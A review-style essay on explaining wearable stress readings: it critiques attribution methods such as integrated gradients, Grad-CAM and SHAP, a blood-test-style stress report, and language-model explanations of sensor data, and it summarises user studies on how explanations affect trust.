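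In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) tested integrated gradients on a network that estimates heart rate from wrist PPG. They calculated attributions for both the moments and the frequencies in the signal. Deleting the top 3 percent of frequencies changed the estimated heart rate by 66 beats a minute on average, while deleting the top 3 percent of moments changed it by only 10. Part of this gap is expected because removing one frequency alters the whole window. But the network's estimate was also closer when it received only the top frequencies (off by 38 beats a minute) than when it received only the top moments (off by 95).

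An error of 38 beats is still very large, so the network used much more than these frequencies. The frequency plots helped explain individual mistakes, though. In one window where the estimate was 27 beats off, the highest attributions were for frequencies unrelated to the heart, such as those from motion. Users could easily dismiss a stress alarm that came with an explanation like that.

Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the output in a deletion test may drop only because the altered input looks unlike the training data. They found no empirical test that could distinguish this effect from a fault in the network or in the attribution method, so they justified their method with mathematical properties instead. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) cites evidence that deletion test scores depend on how the inputs are altered, so it uses two kinds of alteration.

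Deleting many inputs at once can also hide their effects. Suppose a skin response raises the output by 0.3 and warm skin lowers it by 0.3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so an explanation that correctly ranks them highest gets a score of zero. Jang and colleagues instead remove inputs one at a time and add up the sizes of the changes, which in this case gives 0.6.

Jang and colleagues compared methods on intensive care data, using a network that predicted whether patients would die. Integrated gradients did worse than a newer method, Extrmask, on a conventional deletion test, but better on the new test, scoring 0.34 to Extrmask's 0.20. Their own method scored 0.37, but its lead over ordinary integrated gradients is within the margin of error on these data. Integrated gradients may therefore be more faithful than earlier comparisons suggested, although its plots can mislead people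 who read them as a list of recognised features.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to be complete trivially pass a completeness test, which is sometimes also used to test faithfulness. Integrated gradients is designed to be complete, so its attributions adding up is no evidence of faithfulness beyond what the formula guarantees.

In another test, a researcher replaces the network's weights with random ones, or adds noise to its layers, and calculates the attributions again. If the plot hardly changes, it mostly reflects the signal, because the network no longer contains what it learned. Kechris and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that integrated gradients amounted to an edge detector on a simple one-layer image network. The Salzburg plot might well hardly change either, since the formula multiplies every gradient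 by the height of the signal, and anyone with the trained network could check this in minutes.

Researchers also have to treat each person as one independent case in these tests. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of an ECG model by altering the regions marked as important. The uncertainty about faithfulness was considerably larger when each person, rather than each heartbeat, counted as one case. The Salzburg test sets contain only ten people each, so a faithfulness test there would also have wide margins of error.

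### Explanations in newer stress models

The multimodal network that Tibermacine and colleagues published in October 2026 displays heatmaps made with Grad-CAM. This method weights the output of each filter in the last convolution layer by its average gradient over the window. It then adds up the weighted outputs and replaces negative values with zero, so the map omits evidence against stress. For the model's transformer, Tibermacine and colleagues display attention weights, which measure how much the network used each moment when it combined information across the window.

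The heatmaps highlighted the tall peaks of the ECG, phasic EDA responses and irregular breathing. Tibermacine and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations did not drive the predictions, but the heatmaps can't establish that. Every heartbeat has a tall peak, whether the wearer is calm or stressed, so highlighting the peaks doesn't show whether the network measured the time between them. The irregular breathing is even weaker evidence, because talking also makes breathing irregular, and a network that had only learned to detect the talking in WESAD's stress phase would produce the same heatmap.

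Tibermacine and colleagues judged the heatmaps only by how well they fit physiology. They report no deletion or scrambling test and did not show the heatmaps to users. It is also unclear which trained model the heatmaps describe. The paper gives the combined model's accuracy on new people as 94.8 percent in the abstract, 97.3 percent in the main results and 87.3 percent in a comparison of its components.

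*TEANet* (Ali, Bipro and colleagues, 2025) uses only the pulse signal from the wrist and reports 96.9 percent accuracy on WESAD with leave-one-subject-out testing. One of the paper's two kinds of picture uses UMAP, which places windows with similar values inside the network close together on a flat map. Stressed and calm windows are mixed in the early layers and form separate groups near the end. This shows that the network separates the classes, which its accuracy already implied, but not what in the pulse the network used to separate them.

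The other picture shows the outputs of the 32 filters in the last convolution layer for a calm and a stressed window. The patterns differ, but Ali and colleagues don't trace them back to particular heartbeats or calculate how much each filter contributed to the answer. A wearer couldn't learn from either picture why the watch gave an alarm. Ali and colleagues didn't test either picture for faithfulness, and no users evaluated them.

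Even a perfectly faithful explanation may have little to do with stress. *Implementation of a Stress Biomarker* (2025) describes a transformer trained on about 137,000 measurements from residents of Sejong, South Korea, that was about 98 percent accurate. The labels came from the measuring device's own HRV-based algorithm. SHAP ranked a measure of autonomic nervous system balance highest, followed by the steadiness of the heartbeat, and the paper presents this as a sign that the model learned the physiology of stress.

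But the device calculates its stress level from HRV and autonomic balance, so a network that copies the device well should depend on them too. The paper acknowledges that the network reproduces the device's score and was not trained on clinical measures of stress. If the device gives a relaxed person a high score, the network should do the same, and a faithful explanation would show how the network reached that score even though the score is wrong.

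## A stress report modelled on a blood test

A heatmap or attribution plot is of little use to a patient who has never seen one. In *Medically-oriented design for explainable AI for stress prediction from physiological measurements*, Jaber, Hajj and colleagues (2022) therefore lay out the explanation like a blood test. They argue that doctors and patients already know how to read a measured value next to its normal range, with a mark if it falls outside. They object that earlier methods focus on the mathematical relation between features and predictions and neglect the person who has to understand it.

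The patient sits still for up to three minutes while sensors record ECG, muscle activity, EDA, breathing and temperature. Ninety seconds of good signal are enough to compute 42 features, such as the average heart rate. A random forest that Jaber and colleagues trained on WESAD then estimates the probability of stress.

| Part of the stress report | How it is computed |
|---|---|
| User stress level, 0–100% | The forest's probability of stress |
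| System confidence level | The model's accuracy on past data |
| Test, result and unit | One feature, computed from 90 seconds of signal |
| Reference interval | Middle 95% of the training values that the model counted as evidence against stress |
| Impact | The feature's share of all contributions, positive or negative |
| Star-shaped flag | Red if the result is outside the reference interval, otherwise green |
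| Circle-shaped flag | Red if the impact is positive, otherwise green |

### How SHAP divides the credit

The impact column comes from SHAP, the method that Wang and colleagues used on their sleep features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output. Feature i receives

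φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in that output when feature i also becomes known. The weights make φᵢ the average of this change over all orders in which the features could become known.

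Suppose the average stress probability is 0.20, and the probability rises to 0.40 if only heart rate is known, 0.50 if only EDA is known, and 0.90 if both are known.

| Order | Heart rate adds | EDA adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate first | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| EDA first | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The average of 0.20 plus the two contributions gives the model's output of 0.90. Jaber and colleagues' formula averages over all sets of features, but they also describe SHAP as removing features one at a time. That would give heart rate 0.40 and EDA 0.50, which add up to more than the 0.70 difference between the output and the average.

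The impact of each signal is its contribution divided by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions. With contributions of 0.30 for heart rate and 0.40 for EDA, the impacts are 43 and 57 percent. Contributions of 0.03 and 0.04 would give the same impacts, but the stress probability would be 0.27 instead of 0.90, so readers need to know the stress level to interpret a large impact.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds more. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the division is unique only for a given way of calculating v(S).

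*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares two common ways of filling in unknown features. The first uses values from randomly chosen people, which can produce impossible combinations, such as an average heart rate of 110 with a maximum of 75. The second uses only values that fit the known features, which can credit a feature the model never uses. In one of the paper's examples, a mortality model did not include body mass index, yet body mass index was rated important because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Jaber and colleagues don't say which method they used.

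The choice matters for a stress report because many of its 42 rows measure nearly the same thing. Average, lowest and highest heart rate each have a row, and so do the average and median time between beats. A heart that beats every 955 milliseconds beats 63 times a minute, so the rows for heart rate and time between beats give nearly the same information. If heart rate accounts for 30 percent of the credit, a doctor might see five rows with 6 percent each and overlook it. Adding up the credit for those rows under one heading would make it easier to notice.

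### The same report for a deep network

With 42 features, there are 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, sets to consider. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced a shortcut for decision trees called TreeSHAP. Its running time grows with the square of the trees' depth instead of doubling with every added feature. Jaber and colleagues chose a random forest partly for this reason.

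Deep networks generally have no such exact shortcut. KernelSHAP works for any model by trying a random sample of the sets, so its results vary somewhat between runs. Deep SHAP is faster because it passes contributions backwards through the network, but it treats the features as independent and replaces the network's nonlinear parts with linear approximations. Chen and colleagues classify it as biased, so repeating the calculation won't remove the error. In the example above, heart rate and EDA together raised the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a linear approximation can easily divide such a joint effect wrongly.

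A network that takes the same 42 features could still fill in the report, though the impacts would be approximate. An end-to-end network couldn't, because it takes too many raw numbers to list in a readable table. Li and Liu's convolutional network, for example, receives 28,000 per window. Treating each of its eight channels as a single player would leave only 256 sets of channels to evaluate. The report could then give breathing an impact of, say, 30 percent, but it couldn't distinguish fast breathing from deep breathing, and a whole channel has no reference interval.

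Another option is to let the network predict and use a forest to explain the prediction. Jaber and colleagues mention a "separate, feature-based classifier" for the contributions in their outline. But those contributions would explain the forest's prediction, and the forest may reach the same answer as the network for different reasons, so the report could look plausible without being faithful to the network. Liu and Ning's forests did about as well as their deep networks on EDA, so a designer who wants this kind of report may do better to use a forest for both prediction and explanation.

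### Reference intervals made by the model

A laboratory usually sets a reference interval by measuring healthy people and taking the middle 95 percent of their results. It chooses those people without looking at the result in question. Jaber and colleagues take the same percentiles from what they call the "No Stress Group". For each feature, this group contains all training values with a negative impact, meaning that they pushed the model's prediction away from stress. A value's inclusion does not directly depend on whether the person was in the stress test at that moment.

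Such an interval describes the model, so if the forest has learned something wrong, the interval will contain the same error. Jaber and colleagues found that the two groups of values differed significantly for all 42 features, with some p-values below 10⁻²⁰⁰. But a difference was to be expected, because the forest's own attributions created the two groups. The p-values also treat the windows as independent, even though the windows must overlap heavily. About 323 of the 1,640 are stress windows, which would total eight hours at 90 seconds each, but WESAD contains less than three hours of stress.

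The breathing intervals show how the report can be wrong. The reference interval is 14.5 to 19.3 breaths a minute and the stress interval is 9.0 to 14.4, so the report treats slow breathing as a sign of stress. Yet Jaber and colleagues cite studies in which stress made people breathe faster. Breathing probably slowed in WESAD's stress test because participants were talking, and people take fewer breaths when they talk. A relaxed patient who sits quietly and breathes ten times a minute would get a red star.

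The interval for average heart rate is also doubtful. It runs from 53 to 75 beats a minute, but participants in one of the experiments that Jaber and colleagues use as a standard averaged 78 when unstressed. A typical calm participant in that experiment would therefore get a red star too.

To check the impacts, Jaber and colleagues counted how often a positive impact went with a value outside the reference interval, and published the counts for 120 windows from one part of the data. For wrist temperature, 117 of the 120 windows were outside the interval and had a positive impact, so both flags would be red almost all the time, even though only about a fifth of the windows in the whole dataset are stressed. Presumably the people in this sample had cooler wrists than the people whose data was used to set the interval, which starts at 34 degrees. The result still passed the statistical test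 because the two measures agreed in all but one window.

They also tested whether the intervals stay the same when the data change, and reported an average difference of 16.8 percent, which they consider small. Their formula divides the shift by twice the original value, so the actual shift is about a third of that value. A shift that large would move the middle of the heart rate interval from 64 to about 85 beats a minute.

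The two kinds of flag agreed 80 percent of the time, varying little across the four parts of the data. Both come from the same SHAP values, so their agreement measures how well a simple range summarises the forest, not whether either flag is right about stress. For four features, mostly from chest EDA and muscle activity, the flags disagreed more than half the time. The ranges for average chest EDA overlap, at 0.8 to 6.7 for the reference and 3.2 to 18.2 for stress. A reading of 5 therefore gets a green star even if the forest counts it towards stress, in which case a patient would see a green star and a red circle in the same row.

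### One confidence figure for everyone

Jaber and colleagues tested the forest on each quarter of the data in turn and got F1 scores of 0.93, 0.63, 0.91 and 0.64. The average of 0.78 is clearly better than the 0.33 from always answering "stressed". They describe separating the data by person, and the large differences between the scores suggest they did so here, because shuffled, overlapping windows would have given four similar scores. If so, the forest works very well for some people and poorly for others.

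The report's "system confidence level" is the model's past accuracy, so it is the same for every patient, whether the reading is clear or borderline and whether or not the patient resembles the students in WESAD. Accuracy also makes the model look better at detecting stress than it is, because 80 percent of the windows are calm, and a model that labelled every window calm would be 80 percent accurate.

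The stress level is also easy to misread. It is a probability, so it measures how likely stress is, not how strong, yet its scale runs from "not stressed" to "extremely stressed". Mild stress that the forest detects easily could get 95 percent. In a sample report with a stress level of 63 percent, Jaber and colleagues attribute the remaining 37 percent of "uncertainty" to the features with green flags. Those features did lower the output, but a forest can also be wrong when every feature indicates the same result.

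A more useful figure would be the share of past readings with a similar output that came from stressed people. If the forest were well calibrated, about 63 percent of readings with outputs near 0.63 would come from stressed people. It probably isn't, because each tree was trained on about equal numbers of stressed and calm windows, which tends to raise the outputs. Jaber and colleagues don't report checking the forest's calibration.

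People seem to act on confidence figures. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 72 participants trusted the AI more when its confidence in a case was higher. Explaining the individual prediction made no significant further difference to their trust. If readers of stress reports respond the same way, an incorrect confidence figure could do more harm than a poor impact column.

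### Three psychiatrists and no patients

Jaber and colleagues sent the report, with instructions, to three psychiatrists. All three thought it gave them the explanation they needed, and they rated its parts as moderately to extremely useful, but two doubted that it would explain enough to patients. Two found its organisation a little confusing. When asked about its value for diagnosis, one psychiatrist answered "not at all", one "slightly" and one "very useful".

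The main argument for the format is that patients will understand it because they know blood tests, but this is untested because no patient took part. Familiarity could even mislead them, since people have learned to trust the ranges on a blood test and this layout includes no warning that its ranges come from a model trained on a few graduate students. Jaber and colleagues suggest a shorter version with perhaps only heart rate, breathing and temperature. It would be easier to read, but two of those three rows have the faulty intervals described above. They also planned to collect better data in a study with about 50 people and to interview users and psychiatrists.

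### From tables to sentences

Later researchers have mostly tried to explain SHAP values in words. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), even expert participants found SHAP plots confusing. One called them "too difficult for me", and another preferred written text. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds text from a language model to the charts. The results of testing this with users in a health case study were encouraging but preliminary.

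The text seems to help people understand the model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which general users found a written account more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93 percent of cases. Their understanding of the model, measured with objective questions, also tended to improve greatly. A dialogue may help too. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), non-experts' average score for objective understanding of SHAP explanations rose from 0.48 to 0.80 after they discussed the explanations with a model built for that purpose, and to 0.60 with a general one. None of these experiments used stress readings, and a written account could convince users even when the stress model had misclassified the interval.

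Language models can also explain wearable data directly, without SHAP. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Fitbit feature that lets users ask questions about their own data. The model may name a cause that the sensors never recorded. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It used 829 days from three datasets on college students, each a day when a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low for that student. Three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) explained each day with different amounts of data and two kinds of instructions, producing 14,922 explanations.

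Another language model checked every explanation against 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it named a cause without support in the data. When the models were simply asked to explain the day, their explanations failed more than two checks on average. The most common fault was naming an unsupported cause, such as stress. Telling the models to stay within the evidence cut the failures by about 40 percent. More data didn't reliably help. On one dataset, adding phone use, classes and deadlines left the failure rate at 17 percent, perhaps because a deadline can seem to explain a bad night even when the two are unrelated.

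These figures need some caution because the simple request asked what may have caused the unusual day, so a model could hardly answer without naming a cause. The scoring is also partly a matter of judgement, since two of the researchers agreed on whether an explanation had any fault in only 75 of 100 cases. Larger models may do better. But the researchers counted "may suggest stress" as a fault when nothing in the data pointed to stress, and that seems right for a wearer who has no other record to compare the explanation with.

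*LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) tested such messages on twenty university students, who wore a cheap wristband for four days and received explanations and advice from a language model over WhatsApp. Their rating of how well they understood health data rose from 3.05 to 3.60 out of 5, and their trust in AI rose by the same amount. There was no control group and the students rated themselves, so they may have felt better informed without understanding more. In a separate test, the language model's heart rate estimates were off by 12 beats a minute on average, more than twice the rise that stress caused in the arithmetic experiment in the first section. The model gave an estimate for every stretch of signal, including the 30 percent that a conventional program rejected as too poor.

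*Bloom* (2025) shows why a control group matters. Users of an exercise app with a language model reported 334 more metabolic-equivalent minutes of activity than before, and users of the same app without the language model reported 346 more. Without the second group, the increase could have been credited to the language model.

Wearers can also supply the missing causes themselves. In *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights* (Brown, Moon and colleagues, 2026), seven students wore a Garmin watch for two weeks, and six of them continued for another two. They tagged 269 events and could see them plotted over their heart rate, HRV and Garmin stress score. One student noticed that the stress readings fell as meetings went on and decided to try positive self-talk before them. Tagging avoids invented causes, because the student knows the meeting happened. It doesn't prove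 that the meeting caused the reading, and seven people are too few to show that the tool reduces stress.

Coloured marks were a problem here too. The tool shows a fall in HRV in red, and HRV fell by an average of 7 to 13 milliseconds after prayer, journaling and other mindful activities. Heart rate also fell, which is usually a sign of relaxation. Brown and colleagues suggest that concentration temporarily lowers HRV, but a student who sees only the red bar might conclude that prayer is stressful.

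## How users respond to stress readings and to explanations of them

The argument for explaining stress readings to wearers is based on three claims. The readings are often wrong or ambiguous. People still act on them, or revise how they think they feel. And wearers who know what produced a reading can compare it with their situation, for example by remembering that they had just climbed a flight of stairs, instead of having to believe or ignore a label that says only "high stress".

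Good evidence supports the claim about errors, since even a fairly good detector can be wrong in three out of four alarms in daily life. Only user studies can test the other two claims, which are about people.

### What a label does to a feeling

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, gave 64 people feedback from their EDA. One group was told the feedback meant "alert and engaged", another was told it meant "stressed", and a control group got no interpretation. The label significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions. Participants described strategies for testing the system but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

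EDA rises with every kind of arousal, so the signal could not show which label was right. People believed the label "stressed" even though the sensor had not measured stress. Hollis and colleagues suggest that designers could also exploit this effect. A student might well be calmer in an exam if her watch labeled her racing heart "alert", but the data would not support that label any better than "stressed". "Your body is more active than usual" would be a more accurate message, though a less exciting one.

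The same researchers surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic stress tracking. Many respondents expected objective measurements of their emotional experiences. Hollis's (2018) dissertation, *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'*, reports why these people wanted the data. Those who wanted to track calories mostly hoped to reach a goal or improve (63 percent), whereas those who wanted to track stress or mood mainly hoped to understand themselves. People who use a device to learn something new about themselves have a reason to believe its reading when it conflicts with how they think they feel.

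In one of the dissertation's experiments, changing the stated purpose of a stress tracker did not significantly affect people's well-being. Participants used the tracker during a timed test with mathematical word problems. The instructions presented it to one group as a way to reduce stress, to another as a way to reduce stress with a relaxation strategy, and to a third as a way to gain accurate self-knowledge. A fourth group was given no goal. Hollis had expected that pressure to be less stressed might backfire, but it didn't. The earlier experiment varied the meaning of the signal, whereas this one varied the tracker's stated purpose, which a person can easily ignore.

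### Worry, checking and too much trust

A wearer who believes a false alarm may start to worry, and worry raises heart rate, so the next high reading could reflect real stress. Murphy (2026), in *Smart watches, health trackers can cause anxiety among some users*, warns that hypervigilance towards the body can quickly lead to a cycle of worry and reassurance-seeking. Agate (2026), in *Why Cumulative Stress Tracking Motivates Healthier Habits but Risks Compulsive Number-Checking*, reports the same concern about scores that add up stress over time, because some users misinterpret normal fluctuations. Both are press articles that describe the risk but do not measure how common it is.

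In the nationally representative Canadian survey *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, 43.6 percent of sleep wearable users thought the device had a positive effect on their stress, 49 percent noticed no effect and 4.3 percent reported a negative one. The last figure represents only ten people, so the true share could easily be 2 or 8 percent. The survey may also have missed people who stopped wearing a device because it worried them. These figures reflect users' impressions, and someone who bought a watch in January and felt better in June may credit the watch for an improvement caused by the change of season.

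Watching one's body signals can also help. In *Mindfulness-based stress reduction training supplemented with physiological signals from smartwatch*, participants who followed their body signals on a watch became less stressed and more mindful, but their anxiety and depression did not improve. The study concludes that awareness of the body is not enough without an accepting, unworried attitude towards it, and that focusing too much on bodily symptoms may make anxiety worse. A stress reading may therefore alarm some wearers even if it calms others.

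The harm is hard to estimate because several studies, including the large Garmin study in the Netherlands and the experiments with an emotion meter described below, screened out people with poor mental health. Screening protects participants, but it also excludes the people most likely to check their readings compulsively. Reassuring results from these samples therefore provide little evidence about that group.

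Worry and excessive trust both come from believing that the reading is right. Karow's *Too Much Trust?* (2026), a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, refers in its subtitle to an "accuracy perception gap" in wearables. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) gives earlier evidence of such a gap. It cites an experiment in which users judged even entirely random outputs moderately accurate. It also describes users of KnowMe, a program that infers personality from social media posts, who thought the program more credible than their own account of themselves.

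### Three versions of the same stress prediction

None of this shows that an explanation would help. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested that directly in *Prediction for Retrospection* with MindScope, an app that estimates stress from a phone's data on location, movement, noise level, and screen and app use. MindScope uses boosted trees rather than a deep network and has no wearable sensor, but its users received stress estimates much as someone with a stress watch does.

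Thirty-six Korean university students used the app for 25 days. For the first ten, they reported their stress four times a day so that the app could build a personal model. For the next fifteen, the app estimated their stress as low, moderately high or high, and they confirmed or corrected each estimate. Every student used three versions of the app for five days each, in varying order. One showed only the stress level. Another added the kinds of data that had raised the estimate, such as "sleep" or "social activity". The most detailed version listed five specific behaviours, such as using an app more than usual. These behaviours were chosen with SHAP, the method also used for the "blood test" report.

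Kim and colleagues first tried to display the SHAP values in radar and bar charts, but used words in the final version. Members of their own team couldn't interpret the charts. One asked whether an activity value near the edge of the chart meant they had walked too much or should walk more.

On a seven-point scale, students rated the usefulness of the explanation 0.75 points higher with categories than with the stress level alone, and 0.97 points higher with details. The difference between categories and details was not significant. The gains over the stress level alone are unsurprising, because that version had no explanation to rate. Trust and perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between the three versions.

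In interviews, 62 percent of students preferred the detailed explanations, 27 percent the categories, and about 10 percent the stress level alone. Those who preferred the categories liked having something left to work out. One student who saw "social activity" began going through the social activities of the past few hours. The detailed explanations were more concrete, but students noticed more often that the details didn't match what they remembered doing.

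The app's estimates were poor. Students confirmed 1,177 of 1,842 (63.9 percent), but an app that always answered "low" would have been right nearly as often, because 61.5 percent of the students' own reports in this phase were "low". The 63.9 percent may also overstate the app's accuracy, since students saw its answer before giving their own. One student recalled wondering about a rating of "high" and then coming to agree with it. This could reflect better recall, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or the deference that Hollis and colleagues found. Asking for the student's answer first would have helped to distinguish the two.

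Students also acted on the explanations, sometimes on weak grounds. One noticed that high stress coincided with a lot of walking and considered travelling only by car to see if stress would fall. But SHAP shows how walking data contributes to a model's prediction, not whether walking causes stress. The student may have walked more on days full of appointments, in which case travelling by car would not reduce the stress. Still, the student spoke of this as an experiment, and trying it for a week is more sensible than believing the app.

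Other students used the explanations to find faults, as supporters of explaining readings would expect. One objected that people may go to bed late because they are having fun, so short sleep is a doubtful sign of stress. Of the 118 answers to the app's question about why an explanation was not useful, 100 included that the analysis was incorrect and 89 that it was unrelated to how the student experienced stress.

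Students' average score on the 40-point Perceived Stress Scale fell by about 3.6 points over the study. About 3 points of that fall came in the first ten days, before any student had seen an estimate or an explanation. The study had no control group, and the fall may have come from regular self-reporting, the time of the semester or chance, but there is no sign that the explanations caused it.

### An emotion meter with its workings visible

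Springer and Whittaker studied when an explanation raises or lowers confidence, using a system called the E-meter. Users write at least 100 words about an emotional experience, and a gauge moves towards green for positive or red for negative. The system is a linear regression with weights for 600 words, and its average error is about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In one version users see only the gauge, and in the other each word is also coloured by its weight. Because the model does little more than add up these weights, the colours are close to a complete and faithful explanation, which no one can claim of a heatmap of a deep network.

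In an interview study of twelve students, six at first saw only the gauge, and three of them formed an accurate idea of how it worked. One student thought it might react to tone of voice. Another thought it was inaccurate and impossible to interpret, but understood the error after seeing the colours. The gauge had counted "best friend" as positive in a text about a best friend getting arrested.

In the main experiment, each of the 41 participants used only one version. Springer and Whittaker asked them how positive they thought their text was, how positive they thought the meter had rated it, and how accurate the meter was, then compared the first two answers. The table shows accuracy ratings calculated from the published regression equation, on what appears to be a seven-point scale.

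| Gap between the writer's rating and the meter's | Perceived accuracy, gauge only | Perceived accuracy, coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The colours lowered writers' confidence in the meter when its reading matched their own assessment and raised it when the reading was far off. Writers who got an accurate reading lost confidence when they saw that the meter had rated "thrilled" in "not thrilled" as very positive. Those who got an inaccurate one could see that it at least had some basis in their words, and one wrote that the meter had rated the words "almost correctly".

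When users saw the gauge alone, perceived accuracy fell closely in line with the gap (a correlation of −0.90), but with the colours the correlation was only −0.18 and not significant. The colours seem to have made users worse at rejecting wrong readings and accepting right ones, which casts doubt on the claim that explanations help people check readings.

The lower ratings from people who saw how the meter worked may be reasonable. They were asked how accurate it was, and may have judged the method as well as the one result they saw. A program that ignores the word "not" gets answers right partly by luck, so 5.6 may be a better-informed rating than 7.0. But this can't justify the higher ratings from people whose reading was wrong. With 41 participants, the exact point at which the colours start to help is also very uncertain.

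An explanation can reduce users' trust even when the model is right. The meter counted the word "I" as slightly negative, and students thought this was a mistake, although frequent use of "I" is associated with low mood. Wearers could similarly distrust a stress watch that cites skin temperature, because few of them know that cool hands can be a sign of stress.

### Objections to explaining more

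These results raise the objection that explanations can make people trust wrong readings. Springer and Whittaker also cite work in which animations that only simulated transparency made users overconfident in a system even when it made errors. A well-written paragraph from a language model might make users more overconfident than coloured words do.

The usual suggestion is to make the explanation tentative. Kim and colleagues propose that an app say it guesses the user is under some stress and ask what the user thinks. That seems wise, but they did not test the wording, and people in Hollis and colleagues' experiment deferred to the system even though they had ways to test it.

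Leaving out the explanation doesn't prevent excessive trust. In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 74 people used both versions of the E-meter. Before trying them, participants expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards, 37 preferred it and 37 preferred the plain gauge. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the gauge said, wrongly, that it took the whole context of their writing into account. Both versions use the same word-by-word model. These users liked the gauge partly because they couldn't see its limits.

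Explanations may also overload people. Thirteen of the 74 participants called the coloured words distracting or gave a similar reason for preferring the gauge. Scores on a standard questionnaire showed no difference in workload between the versions. Colours that appear while someone is typing are a harder test of overload than a message shown after an alarm. A few of the interviewed students wanted to see only the emotionally heavy words.

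Springer and Whittaker recommend showing a simple result first and the details on request, for example behind a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". This suits a watch, whose screen has room for perhaps ten words. They also see an advantage in simple feedback because it hides possible errors, but this is a poor fit for stress monitoring. Hiding an error may be harmless when a meter gives a diary entry the wrong rating. However, wearers need to know when a stress reading may be wrong because they were climbing stairs, so the short first message should already mention the stairs.

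The most practical objection to explaining stress readings is that developers should make them more accurate first. In the MindScope study, students who trusted the app more also found it more useful (a correlation of 0.68), and perceived accuracy correlated with usefulness about as strongly. Explanations did not significantly change trust or perceived accuracy. If developers had to choose, a much better model would clearly be preferable to a better explanation.

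For daily stress, though, that choice isn't available yet, and better accuracy would solve only part of the problem. A sensor that measured arousal perfectly still couldn't distinguish an argument from a first date, but the wearer can if she knows that the watch responded to her heart and not to her thoughts. Explanations are most useful when the wearer has information that the system lacks.

By the same logic, a system should correct an error when it can, rather than explain it to the wearer. If the watch can detect that the wearer has just climbed stairs and infer that this probably raised her heart rate, it shouldn't sound a stress alarm and then explain why it may be wrong. Designers could use such explanations in testing to find alarms that the watch ought to suppress. The wearer would then need explanations only for cases that the software can't resolve, or can't resolve yet.

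### Six questions after a flight of stairs

A request to explain a stress reading can mean several things. Suppose a woman climbs four flights of stairs to her office and sits down. Two minutes later her watch reports high stress, though she feels fine. The watch ignores heart rate while she is moving, but hers is still raised from the climb. The answers below use invented readings, and the confidence figure comes from the earlier example of a detector with 85 percent sensitivity and specificity.

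| Her question | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Why this reading? | Your heart rate was 102 beats a minute. It is usually about 70 when you sit. |
| Why now? | You sat down two minutes ago after climbing stairs. The watch pauses stress readings during movement and had just started again. |
| How sure is it? | Not very. About one in four of these alarms is right, and the stairs are a likely cause of this one. |
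| What was measured? | Your pulse and movement at the wrist. The watch cannot measure what you feel or why. |
| What should I do? | Nothing, if you feel well. Your heart rate should soon fall. You can mark the alarm as wrong. |
| Who sees it? | You do. The reading is on your phone and in your account with the manufacturer, and you have not shared it with anyone else. |

Attribution methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients help only with the first row, and even there they need a comparison that makes sense to the wearer. An explanation such as "Heart rate contributed 0.31" suits a developer, but a wearer can use a comparison with her own usual heart rate while sitting. The watch has to collect that baseline first, so a new owner may not have one.

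A user who asks "Why now?" wants to know why the watch gave an alarm now but not a few minutes earlier, when she was on the stairs and her heart was beating even faster. A correct list of inputs for this one window would leave her puzzled. The watch gave no alarm on the stairs because a rule outside the model paused the readings, so an explanation that covers only the network would miss the reason.

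The confidence figure has to come from records of past alarms that wearers confirmed or rejected in daily life. The model's own output isn't enough, as the report modelled on a blood test showed, and neither is its laboratory accuracy. Counting alarms shortly after exercise separately would be better still, because one in four is probably too generous for those. This row matters because a stated confidence can change how much people trust a system.

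A watch's stress reading depends partly on what its makers mean by stress. Koh, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in their systematic review, *Exploring Data-Driven Approaches to Stress Management*, that how designers think of stress strongly influences the systems they build. Wearers who think of stress as having too much to do should know if "stress" on their watch means a fast pulse.

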